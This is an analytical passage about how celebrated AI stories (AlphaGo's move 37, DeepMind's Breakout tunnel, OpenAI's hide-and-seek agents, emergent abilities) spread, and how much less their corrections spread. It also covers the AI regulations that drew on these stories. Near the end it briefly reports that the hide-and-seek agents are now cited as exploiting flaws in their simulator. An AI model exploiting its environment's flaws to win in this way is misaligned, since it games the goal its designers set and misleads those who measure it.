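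People have since applied the label to other events. Some commentators called the Chinese plan itself a Sputnik moment for Washington, and according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan. Policymakers and business commentators used the phrase again when DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, according to American Affairs. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, and found that the state and international investors had come to talk about AI in similar terms. That may be one reason the phrase caught on, since a sense of emergency helps both officials who want a budget and investors who want a market.

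### Forecasts and a retirement

AlphaGo did prove some forecasts wrong when it beat one of the best human players in 2016. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told *Wired* that beating the best humans would take perhaps ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in *Superintelligence*, assuming that programs kept improving at the same rate.

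It is harder to show that the match changed what researchers expected of AI in general. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, shortly after the match, but nobody had asked a comparable group the same questions before it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2060. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the date had hardly changed, although move 37 had been famous for six years. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between those two surveys, and they are a much more likely cause of the change than the match.

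Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as those players had played. Their median estimate was about 17 years away. They knew that AlphaGo had won, but also that it had needed far more practice than any person.

The clearest personal effect was on Lee Sedol, who retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". By then, several programs were stronger than the AlphaGo he had played. Lee's reason was that people could no longer win, which would have applied equally if AlphaGo had beaten him with ordinary moves.

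### "Move 37" as a catchphrase

Much of the fame of AlphaGo's move 37 came from the public. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's makers, watched the game with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, where even the commentator paused at the move. Dharna and colleagues report his recollection that he only realized how unexpected it was when he saw articles and even T-shirts about it.

By January 2025, "Move 37" had become a general term. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defined it in a widely shared post as the point when an AI trained by trial and error finds actions that are "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". DeepSeek had just published its model's "aha moment", and many people were looking for signs that reward training would do for language models what it had done for Go programs.

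Hassabis used the phrase in the same way in March 2026, in an essay for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary. He wrote that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer code, had its "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two four-by-four grids takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The comparison undersells this result, because anyone can check it by working through the algebra, whether or not experts find it surprising.

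In the essay, Hassabis writes that move 37, a "single creative play", showed that DeepMind had the techniques to begin on real scientific problems. But he also writes that he knew the techniques were ready "the moment we won the match", which credits the win rather than the move. His examples support the second explanation. AlphaProof, which he calls AlphaGo's most direct descendant, proves mathematical statements using AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Those methods would have been just as useful if AlphaGo had won without any memorable moves.

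According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when he wrote this and became its chairman in August. He therefore had a professional interest in linking the company's best-known moment directly to its current products. He also quotes Lee Sedol, who now calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future".

### What hide-and-seek passed on

When a program beats a Go champion, it is news however the program plays. Hide-and-seek had no human champion to beat, and its reward curves meant little to outsiders. The result was the behaviour in the videos, so in this case it makes little sense to ask what effect the score would have had without the story.

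The study added to existing research on open-ended training, in which the tasks keep changing as the agents improve. Rui Wang and colleagues had published POET, a system that invents new obstacle courses for its own agents, in January 2019, eight months before the hide-and-seek videos. DeepMind had also trained teams of agents to play capture the flag.

DeepMind's XLand, from July 2021, looks most like a successor to OpenAI's hide-and-seek work. Its agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated worlds, and DeepMind then tested them on games it had held back, including forms of hide-and-seek. OpenAI had varied the arena but kept the same basic game, and its agents transferred poorly to other tasks. XLand varied the game itself and made performance on unfamiliar games the main measure of success. This design would be a natural response to OpenAI's transfer results, but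 DeepMind could also have arrived at it from its own earlier work.

*AgentGarten*, the 2026 study that had a language model play a version of the game, explicitly treats the shelters and ramps of 2019 as "hallmark milestones" and compares its own players with them. The six stages have become a benchmark, although they record only the order in which one set of agents learned to beat another in one simulator.

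### Emergent abilities in policy

The idea that AI models acquire abilities without warning reached governments quickly. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential proposal for rules on the most capable models. One of its main reasons for regulating them was that "dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly". On 1 November that year, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It attributed some of AI's risks to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

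Both documents came out after Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the jumps were largely an effect of the metric. Their argument does not make the documents wrong, since an ability can be hard to predict even if it improves gradually. The Bletchley wording makes no claim about sudden jumps.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had already argued in February 2022, four months before Wei and colleagues' paper, that developers could predict how a large model's loss would fall but not which specific abilities it would have. So regulators would probably have heard about unpredictable abilities even if nobody had drawn the famous curves.

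The rules that followed rely mostly on how much computing is used to train a model. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them above 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds make sense if more computing tends to bring more ability, whether gradually or in jumps. The mirage argument is therefore little reason to repeal these rules, though it doesn't suggest that anything special happens at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

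### Whether the corrections reached the same people

Wei and colleagues' paper had more than 5,500 citations by July 2026, according to McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2025, since updated). The gap in citations between original and correction is probably widest for Breakout. The 2015 *Nature* paper has tens of thousands of citations, while the Toybox papers and Atrey and colleagues' study of saliency maps have at most a few hundred between them.

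Such counts exaggerate how many people missed the correction. Most researchers who cite the *Nature* paper are using its method, and the claim about tunnels doesn't matter to their work. Anyone who criticises Wei and colleagues also has to cite them, which adds to the total. The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues also received attention, winning one of the main prizes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2023.

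Later retellings of the cases are more informative. McKenzie, a physicist, describes the sudden jumps and then quotes the mirage argument at length, but adds that it "did not quench interest" in the subject. He calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts do not, whether or not it appears suddenly, so he can accept the mirage argument and still use the word. Yet he later writes that some models perform almost at random until they reach a critical threshold. He also presents Wei and colleagues' paper as a rigorous account of the shock of ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was released five months after the paper appeared.

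Dharna and colleagues' collection of August 2026 tells the story of move 37 almost as people told it in 2016. It relies on Lanctot's memories and on an interview in which David Silver says the move broke every rule players learn and "ended up winning the game". Free programs have been able to evaluate the position since 2019, and they rate other moves about as highly. Lanctot also credits AlphaGo-style creativity with the improvement in human play that Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured, but their study could not separate creative ideas from copied openings.

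The same collection lists the hide-and-seek agents among systems that broke the limits of their environment. The lesson has changed from the early headlines' account of machines inventing tools to one of machines finding flaws in a simulator. This happened without anyone having to refute the original story, because researchers who worry about safety found another part of it more useful.

### Why some corrections spread further

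One possible explanation is that the corrections came too late. The delays varied a great deal:

| Story | When it became famous | First direct test | What the test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout tunnel | 2014–15 | December 2018 | A new version of the game that researchers could edit |
| Move 37 | March 2016 | By 2019 | A free program stronger than AlphaGo |
| Hide-and-seek | September 2019 | In the original paper | OpenAI's own trained networks |
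| Emergent abilities | June 2022 | Spring 2023 | Paid access to GPT-3 and published test results |
| PaLM's Bengali | April 2023 | Within days | The description of the data in Google's paper |

Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the hide-and-seek correction came out with the story and still reached far fewer people. Similarly, readers remembered the Breakout tunnel rather than the program's limits, although the press reported both from the start. Jacobson's February 2015 report for PBS mentioned the tunnel, but also said that the program did badly at games that required planning and could not transfer what it had learned. Koch also reported the poor planning.

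Video helps to explain how the stories shaped belief. In *Remaking Intelligence*, Sormani (2022) analyzed shot by shot a scene from the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* in which Hassabis shows the Breakout agent to an Oxford audience. The film first presents him as a chess prodigy who loved games. It then cuts between the lecture, an attentive listener and the game, so that viewers see the tunnel open as Hassabis says, "it did this amazing thing, it found the optimal strategy". The audience laughs, and he moves on to the potential for general AI. Sormani argues that this editing encourages viewers to accept the claim and leaves them little room to question it. He was interpreting one film and did not measure what viewers concluded.

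The one-brick test has no such scene. Its result is a grid of waiting times, and a viewer would have to watch dozens of trials to see that the agent kept sending the ball to the same column. A failure to transfer is even harder to show on video, because an agent that has learned nothing useful wanders around.

Researchers' incentives also matter. By the time Foley and colleagues tested tunnelling, the field had moved on to stronger agents, and a negative result about an old game gave other researchers little to build on. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about widely used models and offered a general explanation that others could apply to their own benchmarks, which is the kind of correction that earns citations and prizes.

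Cost limited who could check the stories. Schaeffer's group needed only a university budget, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and the BIG-Bench results were public. Training a program to AlphaGo's level cost far more. Facebook used 2,000 specialised processors for nine days to train its own version, ELF OpenGo. OpenAI released the code for its simulated hide-and-seek arenas, but repeating the full experiment would still have meant paying to run hundreds of millions of games.
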